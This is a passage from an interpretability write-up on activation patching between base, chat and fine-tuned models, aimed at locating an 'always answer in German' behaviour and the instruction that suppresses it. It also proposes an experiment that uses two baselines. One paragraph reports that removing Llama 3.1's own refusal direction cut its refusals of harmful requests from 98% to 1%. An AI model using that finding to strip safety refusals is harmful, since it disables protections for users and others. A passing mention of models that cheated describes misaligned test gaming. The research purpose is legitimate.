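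The weights from before fine-tuning are often unavailable too. An outside researcher can't patch a model that a company offers only as a service, and developers of open models don't always release earlier versions. When the behaviour is a habit from ordinary chat training, it also isn't obvious which version counts as the original, because the model may have gone through several stages of training.

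### Activations that the other model cannot use

Copying activations between two models can also fail because the receiving model can't use them. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested this with base models and the chat models trained from them. They copied activations from a true statement in one model into a false statement in the other, and checked whether the answer moved towards "TRUE". Copying from the base model to the chat model almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. They conclude that chat training keeps the old representations usable while adding new ones.

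For an always-on behaviour, the patching direction that often failed corresponds to the restoring patch, from the model with the behaviour into the one without it. If a patch from the always-German model into its original does nothing, the component may be irrelevant, or the original model may be unable to use the output of the fine-tuned component. The second explanation doesn't apply when both runs use the same model, although a patched activation can still be incompatible with the activations around it.

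Some directions transfer from the base model to the chat model better than others. Du and colleagues found that a truth direction computed in the base model worked about as well in the chat model as the chat model's own, but a refusal direction did not. Removing the chat model's own refusal direction from Llama 3.1 cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's version left them at 95%.

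Mixed runs can also produce scores more extreme than either model's own. *Represented but misread* (2026) patched activations between base models and their fine-tuned versions. In one case, the fine-tuned activations lowered the base model's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model itself scored −0.04. A large effect in a mixed run therefore isn't necessarily one that either model produces alone.

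The problem is probably smaller for a light fine-tune than for full chat training, and the coherent answers that Loos and Eberle obtained support this. But even a fine-tuned pair may differ more than a pair of prompts. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) made specialist versions of models by prompting and by fine-tuning. The fine-tuned specialists' internal representations were 1.4 to 6.8 times further apart than those of the prompted specialists, and the gap widened in later layers. This evidence is indirect because the specialists were not made to suppress a behaviour.

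### Using both baselines on one behaviour

None of these studies located the same behaviour with both baselines. Zhao and colleagues came close, but they used their safety prompt on a model that accepted harmful requests and patched models that mentioned goblins or cheated. The experiment with 17 heads compared prompts and patches as ways to repair one model, but did not patch between runs with and without the prompts.

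The comparison would need three runs on each question: the always-German model with a neutral instruction, the same model with "Answer in English", and the original model with the neutral instruction. Patching between the first and second runs uses the suppressed baseline, and patching between the first and third uses the original model as the baseline.

If a component gets a high *R* only with the original model as the baseline, the suppressor probably left it running, as with W in the override model. The component could also cause a side effect of training that happens to affect the score. If it gets a high *R* only with the suppressed run as the baseline, it more likely belongs to the suppressor, provided that the original model could read its activation.

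A high *R* with both baselines would mean that training and the instruction both changed the component's activation in a way that affects the language. This is true of W in the gate model, but also of F in the reversal model, which only relays the German. Agreement between the baselines would therefore narrow the search, but the component found might still be only a relay. The next step would be to restore earlier components in the original model and see whether that also produces German.

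Loos and Eberle have released their code, data and fine-tuned models, including the ones that always answer in German, so other researchers could run this comparison without training a new model.
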